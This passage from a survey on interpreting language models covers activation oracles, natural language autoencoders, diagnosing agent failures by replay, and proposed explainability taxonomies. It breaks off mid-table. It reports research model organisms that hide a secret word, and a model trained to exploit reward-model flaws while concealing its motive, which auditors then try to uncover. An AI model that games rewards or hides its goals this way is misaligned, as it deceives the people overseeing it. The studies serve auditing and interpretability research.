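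These results don't show that a single answer from an oracle is reliable. An oracle that is right 21% of the time is usually wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it answers even when its confidence is low. Both comparisons are also only with methods that look inside the model. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than the best text-only method, in which the model completes a message that begins "The secret is". For each task, the researchers wrote two questions and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts, so a user with a less suitable question should expect somewhat worse results.

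The scores also depend heavily on how the model learned its secret. The 20 Taboo models had learned the game from data that was 90% ordinary chat. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of another model, Qwen3-8B, on the game alone, and an ordinary oracle then found the word in 94% of cases. The two studies differ in other ways too, but such narrow training probably leaves traces that are unusually easy to read. Commercial models go through much more varied training.

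### Reading the model or reading the text

An oracle could also succeed by recovering the input text from the activations and then answering from its own general knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on tasks from earlier work, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text. They used Pan and colleagues' method to train a model to answer from activations, and gave an ordinary copy of the same model only the text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, both got 64% right on average. With Ministral 8B, the copy given the text got 68% and the trained model got 61%. A high score on such a task therefore doesn't show that the explainer's answers reveal anything about the target model.

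In a further test, the explainer had learned facts that the target model had not, and it often used them in its answers. Suppose the explainer has learned that a person named Alice comes from Norway, but the target has not. The explainer can answer "Norway" even if the target's activations encode only her name. A user would conclude that the target has learned this fact too, so the explanation would be wrong about the target even if Alice is Norwegian.

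One experiment partly answers the objection that the oracle only recovers the input text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 fictional characters, then showed them only a name. The oracle, which had never seen the biographies, named details such as a favourite food in about 14% of cases for the open models, compared with about 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The oracle could not have recovered these details from the text, which contained only the name. But 14% is low, and the fine-tuned models were themselves unreliable on these facts. They answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes/no versions.

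*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-authored by Karvonen, still lists hallucination, vagueness and this confusion with the input text as important problems. The researchers changed the training data, the layers and the formula for inserting activations, but they call the gains in capability marginal.

An oracle's answer also depends on how the question is worded. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. One rewording replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had answered out of ethical concern, which already suggests a reason. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation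 Awareness* (2026) asks its oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reverses the two options and averages the results, because the oracle may favour whichever option came last. This precaution is sensible, but it only helps when the possible answers are known in advance.

### An oracle that learned to overlook a word

Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle read a model worse after training on that model's activations, contrary to what one would expect. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) and then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy. All the oracles had the same questions and training recipe and differed only in which model supplied the activations. The table gives the results for models that learned from the game alone and gave hints freely.

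| The oracle learned from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 94% | 99% |
| a model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| a model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The drop from 94% to 71% shows that training on any of these models does some harm, and the drop to 35% is specific to the word. A linear probe could still detect the word in the oracle's own activations. Switching off the oracle's added weights in layers 18 to 23 also made the word considerably more probable again, so the oracle seems to fail at turning the information into an answer.

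A likely cause is that "leaf" influenced every activation the oracle saw during training but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to treat it as background. The paper doesn't test this explanation directly. Its evidence comes from one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret. Still, the result matters for audits, because the most serious secret may well affect everything the model does. It would be safer to train the oracle on an earlier version of the model, but an outside auditor may not have one.

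### Natural Language Autoencoders

A question to an oracle already contains a guess about what to look for. Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, work without one. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a single activation h and writes a description z of it. The reconstructor sees only this description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average reconstruction error,

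L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser affects the error only through the words it samples, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require readable text. In early experiments, some descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to this style.

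They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. For three Claude models, the FVE was roughly 0.3–0.4 after the initial training on summaries and later reached 0.6–0.8.

The most convincing results are cases where the researchers could check what an NLA suggested. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began, and the team later found training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested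 that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

A larger test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models overrate certain habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and it had been trained to adopt these habits and hide the reason. An auditing agent, itself a language model with tools, had to discover that the model knew about these flaws in reward models and was exploiting them. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any set-up. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search worked well by itself and adding the NLA did not help. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

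There are two reasons for caution. First, the team expanded the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which favours tools that supply such evidence, although they checked the grader against reports they had graded by hand. Second, the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents. Some of its descriptions may therefore have come from the verbaliser's weights rather than the activation, the problem Li and colleagues found. This matters a great deal when explaining one particular activation, but hardly at all in an audit, which aims to find out what the model knows.

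*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) applied existing NLAs to lightly fine-tuned versions of their target models without retraining the NLAs. The verbaliser described the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the original model, which revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. Subtracting the original model's activations removes much of what the two models share, so a secret that affects every activation should stand out.

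### Why good reconstruction does not prove a description true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description picks out the right activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. In their example, an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and as the model's decision to soften bad news. If the first part of the description is enough to rebuild the activation, the second can be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

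Even a false claim that affects the reconstruction can leave the score high. Suppose an activation is (5, 1), where the first number reflects apologetic vocabulary and the second reflects the intention to soften bad news, and the mean activation is (0, 0). A description that is right about the vocabulary but states the opposite intention might lead to a reconstruction of (5, −1). The squared error is 4, compared with 26 for guessing the mean, so the description explains 1 − 4/26 ≈ 85% of the variation. This is higher than the typical score of the Claude NLAs, even though the description is wrong about the intention, which is what an auditor wants to know.

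Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a text on Korean history, for example, one description named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Deleting true claims from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the effect on reconstruction is a poor test of any single claim. They recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. These findings all concern claims about the input, which readers can check against the text, and nobody knows how often claims about the model's own processing are false.

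A study in summer 2026 tested how much the descriptions depend on the summaries used at the start of training. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, starting one with Claude's usual summaries and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model then judged what share of the verbaliser's claims fitted the text.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
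|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up with almost the same reconstruction score, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the more plausible NLA's claims less plausible and hardly improved the other's. The scores were similar partly because even the false summaries nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67, so that paragraph can account for most of the score.

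The researchers also added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and it vanished from the descriptions within the first 100 of 780 training steps. So training keeps text only if it helps to tell activations apart, regardless of whether it is true. The study used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe for that model, and its descriptions were much less accurate than those for Claude Opus 4.6. The fall from 21% to 7.6% may therefore not occur in larger models. The near-identical reconstruction scores are more worrying, because they show that descriptions can score well with almost no true claims.

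In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured the same gap using an NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The correct description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy with one false claim edited in, it won only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. A weakness of the test is that it counts the verbaliser's own description as true, although such descriptions often contain errors. Denamganaï also had another model reword the descriptions, which barely affected the reconstruction. This is evidence against a private code between the two halves of the NLA he tested.

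Intervening on the model provides better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the model's activation at that point mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Šekrst and Geld accept that such an edit shows a causal link, but not that the state is a plan or a belief, since an instruction to write about a mouse might have the same effect. They add that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden goals, which auditors most want to find. This is a fair objection, though the Russian answers show that a description can be a useful lead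 even when nobody can verify it directly.

Some researchers are trying to improve the training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) rewards a verbaliser when another model can use its output to answer questions about the source text. This should reduce false claims about the input, which readers can already check, but it does little to make claims about the model's processing more accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that a reconstruction can depend on a claim's wording even when the claim is false, and proposes training the target model itself so that its activations are easier to decode. The explanation would then no longer be purely post-hoc.

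Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, train explainer models on answers that do concern the computation. They get these answers by applying existing interpretability methods to a model to find, for example, what a feature encodes or how much a word influenced an output. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than another model trained to explain it, even a more capable one. Such explanations are easy to test because they predict the results of experiments that someone can run. But the explainer also inherits the flaws of the method that produced its training answers. If that method removed one word at a time, the explainer would learn to rate both "wonderful" and "engaging" as unimportant in the film review example.

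### Is a trained explainer a surrogate model?

The seven questions give these answers.

| Question | Activation Oracle | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | after the target's training | after the target's training |
| Access | activations, and the weights to make the explainer | the same |
| What it explains | the content of one or more activations | the content of one activation |
| Operation | a trained model answers a question | a trained model writes text from which another rebuilds the activation |
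| Unit | free text | free text |
| Vocabulary | the explainer's, prompted by the user's question | the explainer's, shaped by Claude's summaries |
| Check | planted secrets, a comparison with the text alone | reconstruction, editing the description and steering |

The old categories work well for stage and access, since both methods are post-hoc and clearly model-specific. Pan and colleagues' method, for example, had an accuracy between 0% and 20% on six tasks when it used Ministral to explain Llama's activations. The old categories describe less well what the methods explain. A heatmap explains an output, while these methods, like probes, describe what an activation contains, and the model may never use that information. They are "local" only in the sense that the activation comes from one particular input.

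Of the old categories, surrogate models work most like trained explainers. LIME's linear model is itself the explanation, and anyone can compare its outputs with those of the original. A trained explainer is about as large and opaque as its target, doesn't imitate the target's outputs, and produces an explanation that is separate from its own workings. Someone who doubts the explanation can't check it by inspecting the explainer, which may itself need explaining. An NLA's reconstructor is somewhat closer to a surrogate because it learns to reproduce the target's activations, and the FVE measures how well it does, but nobody inspects the reconstructor to understand the target.

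Šekrst and Geld treat the NLA as a surrogate that both stands in for the model and describes it in words. The comparison is a useful warning that a good match on one measure can hide differences elsewhere. But classifying the NLA as a surrogate would lead people to ask how closely it imitates the target model, when the more urgent question is whether the NLA's words come from the activation at all.

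A separate label, "trained explainer", would draw attention to that question. Readers would know to ask what data the explainer learned from, whether it gives the same answer without the activation, and whether rewording the question changes the result. The label would also cover the text generators that write reasons for a classifier's decisions and, more loosely, the diffusion model in DiME. These methods produce very different kinds of explanation, so the label works better as an answer to the sixth question than as one of a set of mutually exclusive categories.

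## Explaining what an agent did over many steps

The methods so far explain one output, or one activation behind it. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. Here it is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. At each step t it has a state sₜ (its instructions, the conversation so far and any notes), takes an action aₜ, often a tool call, and receives an observation oₜ, such as the tool's result. The whole sequence is its trajectory:

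(s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

### One failed booking

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a booking for three people to Friday.

1. The agent looks up the booking and finds three passengers.
2. The customer adds that only two of them will travel. The agent replies "Understood", but its plan still lists three.
3. It searches for Friday flights with three free seats and finds none, although one has two. A Saturday flight has three.
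4. It books the Saturday flight, which the airline doesn't refund.

A heatmap for step 4 would probably highlight the Saturday flight in the search results. That correctly explains why the model wrote that flight number, but the agent went wrong at step 2. Attribution shows what influenced an action, but the mistake here was that the customer's remark didn't influence the agent, so the remark would get a score near zero.

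Tracing the influence on the booking backward leads to the search results and then to the query for three seats. Gradient methods can't measure how the query influenced the results, because the results came from the airline's database and no gradient passes through it. Perturbation methods can test this link by changing the query and running the search again.

### A comparison of static and agentic explanation

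In *From Features to Actions* (2026), Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues tested how far the classic methods carry over to agents. In their static task, models classified job postings as IT or non-IT, and SHAP and LIME scored the words. "Software" pushed predictions towards IT and "accounting" pushed them away. To measure stability, they compared feature rankings across altered inputs. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. These correlations are weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that returned the same ranking for every model would score 1.

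The agent experiments used two benchmarks. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent based on o4-mini served simulated airline customers and completed 28 of 50 tasks. In AssistantBench, an agent based on GPT-4.1 looked for information on the web and completed 2 of 33 tasks. GPT-5 then read the log of each run, without being told the outcome, and marked which of six rules the agent had violated. The table shows the airline results. Its last column comes from a further experiment with SHAP.

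| Rule | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs | Mean SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep track of the state | 52.6% | 19.4% | 0.422 |
| Act in line with the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 0.473 |
| Follow the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 0.090 |
| Notice and recover from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 0.115 |
| Choose the right tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.122 |
| Call tools correctly | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.415 |

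State-tracking errors, like the one in the booking example, were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with such an error succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one. Chaduvula and colleagues report this drop of 36 percentage points as a 49% reduction, which is relative to the success rate without the error.

This result is based on a small number of runs. The percentages fit 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, which doesn't match the 22 failures and 28 successes reported elsewhere in the paper. An exact test on the smaller counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for testing six rules. On AssistantBench, choosing the wrong tool occurred only in failed runs, but with only two successful runs, this is very weak evidence. The judge also marked both of those successful runs as acting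 against the goal, so either the rule or the judge is unreliable there.

Even a solid correlation would not show that state-tracking errors cause failure, because hard tasks may produce both. The judge can also often guess from the log that a run went badly and may then look harder for mistakes. Incorrect tool calls were more common in successful runs, but this does not mean that they helped. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that they were minor errors in more ambitious attempts.

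### Does it follow that attribution cannot diagnose agents?

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that attribution methods cannot reliably diagnose failures in an agent's execution. Their evidence is the SHAP experiment, in which they turned each run into six yes/no values, one per rule, and trained a logistic regression to predict success from them. They then used SHAP to explain the regression, not the agent's language model. They did not apply LIME to the agents.

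The six values don't record when a violation happened, so no method could recover the faulty step from them, whereas the judge had the whole log. The set-up therefore guaranteed the conclusion, which doesn't extend to attribution applied to the agent's actual inputs or steps. The experiment also lacked runs with a known cause of failure, which would have shown whether the judge's diagnoses were right. The booking example supports the paper's position better than the experiment does.

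The paper's own mapping of older methods to agents is also less pessimistic than its conclusion.

| Family | What it would need for agents |
|---|---|
| Attribution | explain each choice of action, given the plan and state |
| Attention analysis | track attention across planning, retrieval and execution |
| Concepts | represent goals, constraints and the purpose of tool calls |
| Mechanistic interpretability | include memory, retrieval and tools |
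| Reasoning traces | link each stated reason to an action and its result |
| Evidence and sources | show which evidence led to which action |
| Counterfactuals | vary plans, tool calls and decisions |
| Faithfulness checks | become a standard part, with replays and rule violations |
| Interactive methods | intervene on state, tools or observations |

This list of requirements doesn't show that anyone has met them. The most practical proposal is the "minimal explanation packet", which combines an explanation with the evidence behind it and some sign of its reliability. For the job classifier, the packet contains the SHAP scores, the posting with its prediction, and the stability of the ranking. For the booking agent, it contains an account of the steps, the log of tool calls and state changes, and the rule violations with a replay check. The packet would at least let a reader notice that the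 plan still listed three passengers.

### Attributing one action to the history

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do apply attribution to an agent's actual history. They divide it into components, such as a message, a tool result or a retrieved memory, and add these one at a time. After each, they measure how probable the model finds the action it eventually took:

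gainᵢ = log p(action | components 1 to i) − log p(action | components 1 to i − 1)

If the probability of a refund rises from 2% to 60% after the agent retrieves a memory, that memory's gain is log 30 ≈ 3.4. A second stage removes sentences from the highest-scoring components and tests each sentence alone.

In one case, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. An earlier message, in which the user said an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800, had the highest gain. The run contained no error in the usual sense, so a method that looks only for failures would have had nothing to explain.

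The evidence is thin, because Qian and colleagues constructed all eight test cases themselves. In 94% of cases, their top-ranked sentence was one that all five annotators had marked, compared with 81% for removing sentences one at a time. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility. The gain is also a Shapley calculation for just one order of the components, so if two messages are each enough to cause the action, the earlier one gets all the credit. The passenger's remark in the booking example would still score about zero.

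### Looking for the decisive step

Other researchers ask directly which step caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by teams of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures from the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best language-model method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

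That low score is partly due to doubtful labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and found 14 doubtful, mostly because the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own error. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

Definitions differ too. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the booking example, that is step 4, because the agent could still have corrected its plan until then. Under the definition in Who&When, the answer is step 2.

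Some failures have no such point of no return. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed airline and retail runs and found an action that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up, and the label marks the point where it did. Always picking the last step, without reading the log, was therefore correct 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs and beat every method tested there. On failures with a verified decisive step, this rule's accuracy fell to about chance. The share of failures with such a step varies widely and reached 87.4% for telecom tasks in a newer benchmark, so a score for finding the decisive step means little unless that share is also reported.

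### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay tests a diagnosis by changing one step and letting the agent continue. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results and runs the later steps again, which is occlusion applied to a trajectory. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several proposed corrections to a step and gives the step a score of 1 if any of them leads to success. If the agent's later steps are random, a step can score 1 by chance. With a 10% chance of success on any rerun, five useless corrections would produce at least one success 41% of the time.

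*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns an agent many times from a given step, with a new decision there, and compares how often the run fails. Rerunning from an early step also redoes every later step, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore picks the latest step where a new decision still measurably changes the outcome.

Changing one step at a time has the same problem with interactions as occlusion. For example, a run might fail only if two steps both go wrong, and each might go wrong 30% of the time when the agent decides it again.

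| What the agent decides again | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither step | 1 |
| One of them | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.09 |

Changing either step alone lowers the failure rate by 0.7. These effects add up to 1.4, but changing both steps lowers the rate by only 0.91. Shapley values divide the 0.91 equally, giving each step 0.455. Shah's method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 on a synthetic model with this total effect. Shah validated the method only on synthetic models, where the answer is known in advance.

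Ma and colleagues tested diagnoses on real agent systems by editing a plan or message and rerunning the task from that point. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. Some agents would have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this with a placebo:

repair = success rate with the replacement action − success rate with the original action

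The same agent continues five times in each condition. If it succeeds four times after the replacement and once after the original, the repair score is 60 percentage points.

Canale and Soulis had 13 recent models diagnose 62 failures in a simulated online shop. Each model saw the whole run and could replace one action, with free-text arguments removed so that it couldn't pass instructions to the agent. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was significant after correction. Five of the failures weren't repaired by any model. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so picking the last step, a shortcut that works on the labelled datasets, doesn't work here.

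A repair can succeed without identifying the original mistake. In the booking example, replacing the search at step 3 with one for two seats would probably save the run, even though the agent lost track of the passengers at step 2. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and describe the score as measuring an effective intervention.

Replay also depends on restoring the situation exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the random number generator's position in its sequence, and including it removed the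 differences. The final grade never changed and no language model took part, so it is unclear how much such errors matter in practice. Hosted language models are also hard to replay exactly, because the same prompt can produce different outputs even at the least random setting.

### Where trajectories fit among the seven questions

"Local" could mean one action or one whole run, and these need different explanations. A good account of why the agent chose the Saturday flight doesn't show where the run went wrong. "Global" doesn't fit a single run either, though it roughly fits the statistics on state-tracking errors, which cover many runs. The third question therefore needs another possible answer, "one run". Even that answer doesn't specify what someone wants to know about the run, such as the first mistake, the step after which the agent could no longer recover, or the easiest repair.

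Replay fits the old category of perturbation, with steps as the unit, but it needs a new kind of access. Researchers must be able to restore the environment as well as call the model, though they do not need gradients. They cannot restore the environment if, for example, the agent has made a booking with a real airline, because the airline will not undo it for a replay.

A diagnosis from logs mostly describes behaviour. "The agent lost track of the passengers at step 2" may be true and useful to a developer, but it doesn't explain why the model kept the old number. Written reasoning in the log might mention a cause, but it may be unfaithful, like any other chain of thought. Replay adds evidence about causes because it can show that correcting the plan makes the run succeed, but it still treats the model as a closed box. Learning why the model ignored the remark would require examining its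 computation at step 2, for example with activation patching.

Activations contain information about failures that is hard to get from the transcript. Naagarajan and Streif scored each run by how far the agent's activations were from those in successful runs. A failed run scored higher than a successful one 78.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% when runs were scored by transcript length and 43.3% when they were scored by a language-model judge. But the signal was spread across the whole activation, and almost no feature from a sparse dictionary was active in failing steps and inactive in successful ones. A developer can therefore use the score to choose which runs to review, but not to find out what went wrong in them.

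## New taxonomies proposed for modern models

The mapping of older methods to agents kept the names of the method families and added requirements to each, but other researchers have tried to redraw the categories. Some keep the old axes and define them more carefully, some sort methods by model architecture, some add dimensions for generative AI, and some start from what the user wants to know.

A good taxonomy should either have mutually exclusive categories or explicitly allow overlap. It should also have a place for new methods, lead different readers to classify a method the same way, and show users how the methods in each category are likely to fail.

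### The old axes, defined more carefully

In *Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity*, Dib and Capus (2025) keep three familiar distinctions: intrinsic or extrinsic (roughly ante-hoc or post-hoc), model-specific or model-agnostic, and local or global. They do so because researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. They reserve "interpretability" for a model that a person can understand directly and "explainability" for justifying a model's decisions. They consider only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, because these are the most common in real-world decision-making.

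Dib and Capus test LIME on a dataset of 569 breast tumours, each labelled benign or malignant. They apply it to a logistic regression, where anyone can check the explanation against the model's weights. For one tumour, they name three measurements as the main drivers of the decision, but only one of these is among the five that LIME selects. Dib and Capus still call LIME's explanation faithful because its simple model predicts "benign", as the regression does. However, two models can agree on a class for different reasons. The three measurements also have the largest weights overall, so they may have overlooked this tumour's values in choosing them, and LIME's explanation may be more accurate than it seems. The labels "local, agnostic, extrinsic" don't help to determine whether the explanation is faithful.

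Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, tried to give the old distinctions a mathematical basis, since they thought existing taxonomies relied mostly on "subjective preferences". They define each type of explainer by what it receives:

- model-agnostic: the model's inputs and outputs
- model-specific: the inputs, the outputs and the model's parameters
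- post-hoc: the inputs, the outputs and the model's parameters

The last two definitions are the same. LIME doesn't need the model's parameters, so it would be agnostic but not post-hoc, although the paper lists surrogate models as both. If a post-hoc explainer could ignore the parameters it receives, LIME would qualify as post-hoc, but every agnostic method would then also count as specific.

The formal definitions did not prevent misclassification either. The paper lists concept embedding models, which Barbiero helped develop, as post-hoc methods, even though they are a variant of the concept bottleneck model and learn their concepts during training.

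### Sorting by architecture

Palikhe and colleagues sorted explanation methods for language models by model architecture in a June 2025 survey, which they expanded in September. An encoder-only model such as BERT represents each word using the words on both sides of it. A decoder-only model such as GPT-4 computes each token using only the tokens before it. An encoder-decoder model such as T5 reads text with one part and writes with another. The researchers argue that these designs process information so differently that explanation methods must be adapted to each.

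In some cases this is clearly right. Progressive Inference, one of the methods they cover, works only because a decoder-only model processes each word using only that word and the ones before it. A single run of such a classifier therefore gives a prediction after every word, the same one it would give if the text ended there. Suppose the probability that a review is positive is 50% before "wonderful", 90% after it and 95% after "engaging". In the method's simplest version, a word's score is the change in probability, so "wonderful" scores 40 points and "engaging" scores 5. With BERT, each shortened text would need a separate run.

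But the architecture has changed how much computation the method needs more than it has changed the method's logic. Like Qian and colleagues' method for agents, it is a Shapley calculation for a single order, so it favours whichever word comes first. Someone who knows the older method can predict that problem without knowing about decoders.

The surveys list feature attribution under all three architectures, but other types under only one. Mechanistic interpretability appears only under decoder-only models, and self-explanation only under encoder-decoder models. Self-explanation is placed there because the examples are versions of T5 trained to give an answer and a reason, although a decoder-only chat model can do the same. The scheme has no obvious place for Steerling-8B, which fills in masked tokens and writes in blocks. Since most large language models are now decoder-only, the top level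 of the taxonomy puts nearly all new methods in the same category.

### More dimensions for generative AI

*Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) adds several dimensions to the classic taxonomy because a generative model's output involves more choices than a classifier's. A classifier makes one decision, but a model that writes a letter also determines its tone, its length and what to leave out.

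- Output scope: does the explanation cover one property of the output, such as its tone, or all of them?
- Interaction scope: does it cover one answer or a whole conversation?
- Modality: does it use one medium, such as text, or several?
- Dynamics: can the user ask for more, and does the explanation choose what to mention?
- Source: does the explanation depend on the design of the model, its training objective, its training data or the prompt?
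- Access: does the method need only outputs, full access, or something in between?
- Explainer: does the model explain itself, or does something else explain it?
- Difficulty: is the case simple or hard to explain?

Difficulty is an odd item on this list because it describes the input, not the method. Schneider includes it because the quality of explanations can depend on it. In one study he cites, GPT-3's explanations became much worse on hard examples, and their quality dropped more than that of human-written explanations. Difficulty is therefore useful to consider when testing a method, but it doesn't help classify one.

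The access category has a similar problem, because Schneider defines white-box access more strictly than he applies it. He defines it as complete access to the model, its training data and its training procedure. Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution method, needs much less than that, yet his table marks feature attribution as white-box, with black-box access as a limited alternative.

The distinction between static and dynamic explanations is more useful. A heatmap is static because it scores every pixel, whether or not the score is interesting. A written explanation is dynamic because it can cover different things for different inputs, such as the colour of a car in one picture and the mood of a landscape in the next. A dynamic explanation can omit the decisive cause, as chains of thought did when they left out planted hints that had determined the model's answer. A heatmap always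 gives that cause a score, though the score may be wrong.

Schneider criticises the usual categories as "not conceptually clean", citing the division between feature attribution and mechanistic interpretability. "Feature attribution" describes what an explanation looks like, while "mechanistic" describes what researchers investigate and how. A method can therefore be both, and attribution patching comes close because it scores internal components. He still sorts the existing methods under four old headings (feature attribution, sample-based, probing and mechanistic interpretability) because readers know the names, and applies his own dimensions only afterwards and more briefly. He also found no technique that explicitly explained a whole interaction, a gap that replay methods for agents have since begun to fill.

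### Starting from the user's question

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) classify heatmaps for image classifiers by the question each one answers. A question can be pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and, on a second axis, it can concern a single class or a group ("Why dog?"). A question can also mix these, as in "Why husky and not some other dog?" The authors classify heatmaps this way because a heatmap doesn't show which question it answers, so people can easily misread it.

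A small example shows how much the question matters. Suppose Integrated Gradients gives these scores to two regions of a picture:

| Question | Fur | Blue eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Why shih-tzu? | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row is the first row minus the second. The fur matters most for the husky score, but it supports both breeds, and the eyes do more to separate them. Elisha and colleagues classify Integrated Gradients as pointwise and class-level, which is how people usually apply it. But the method can explain any single number, including the difference between two class scores or the total for all dogs, so the categories are better suited to classifying questions than methods.

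They also propose four measures of faithfulness that match the questions. For a heatmap that explains why the model chose B over A, one of them is

score = area under the curve of f_A(x_α) − f_B(x_α)

Here x_α is the picture with the most important share α of its pixels blacked out, where α ranges from 10% to 90%. If the husky's probability is 0.7 and the shih-tzu's is 0.2, the difference, shih-tzu minus husky, starts at −0.5. It should rise quickly if the removed pixels separate the breeds. This is still a removal test on unnatural pictures, though Elisha and colleagues report the same trends with blur or noise instead of black pixels.

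Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, ask more broadly why people want explanations. They argue that incompatible goals have slowed the field. For instance, reviewers often demand user studies with a wide range of people even for a tool that only developers will use. Biecek and Samek divide explanation into two cultures, red and blue, named after the attacking and defending teams in computer security.

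| | RED | BLUE |
|---|---|---|
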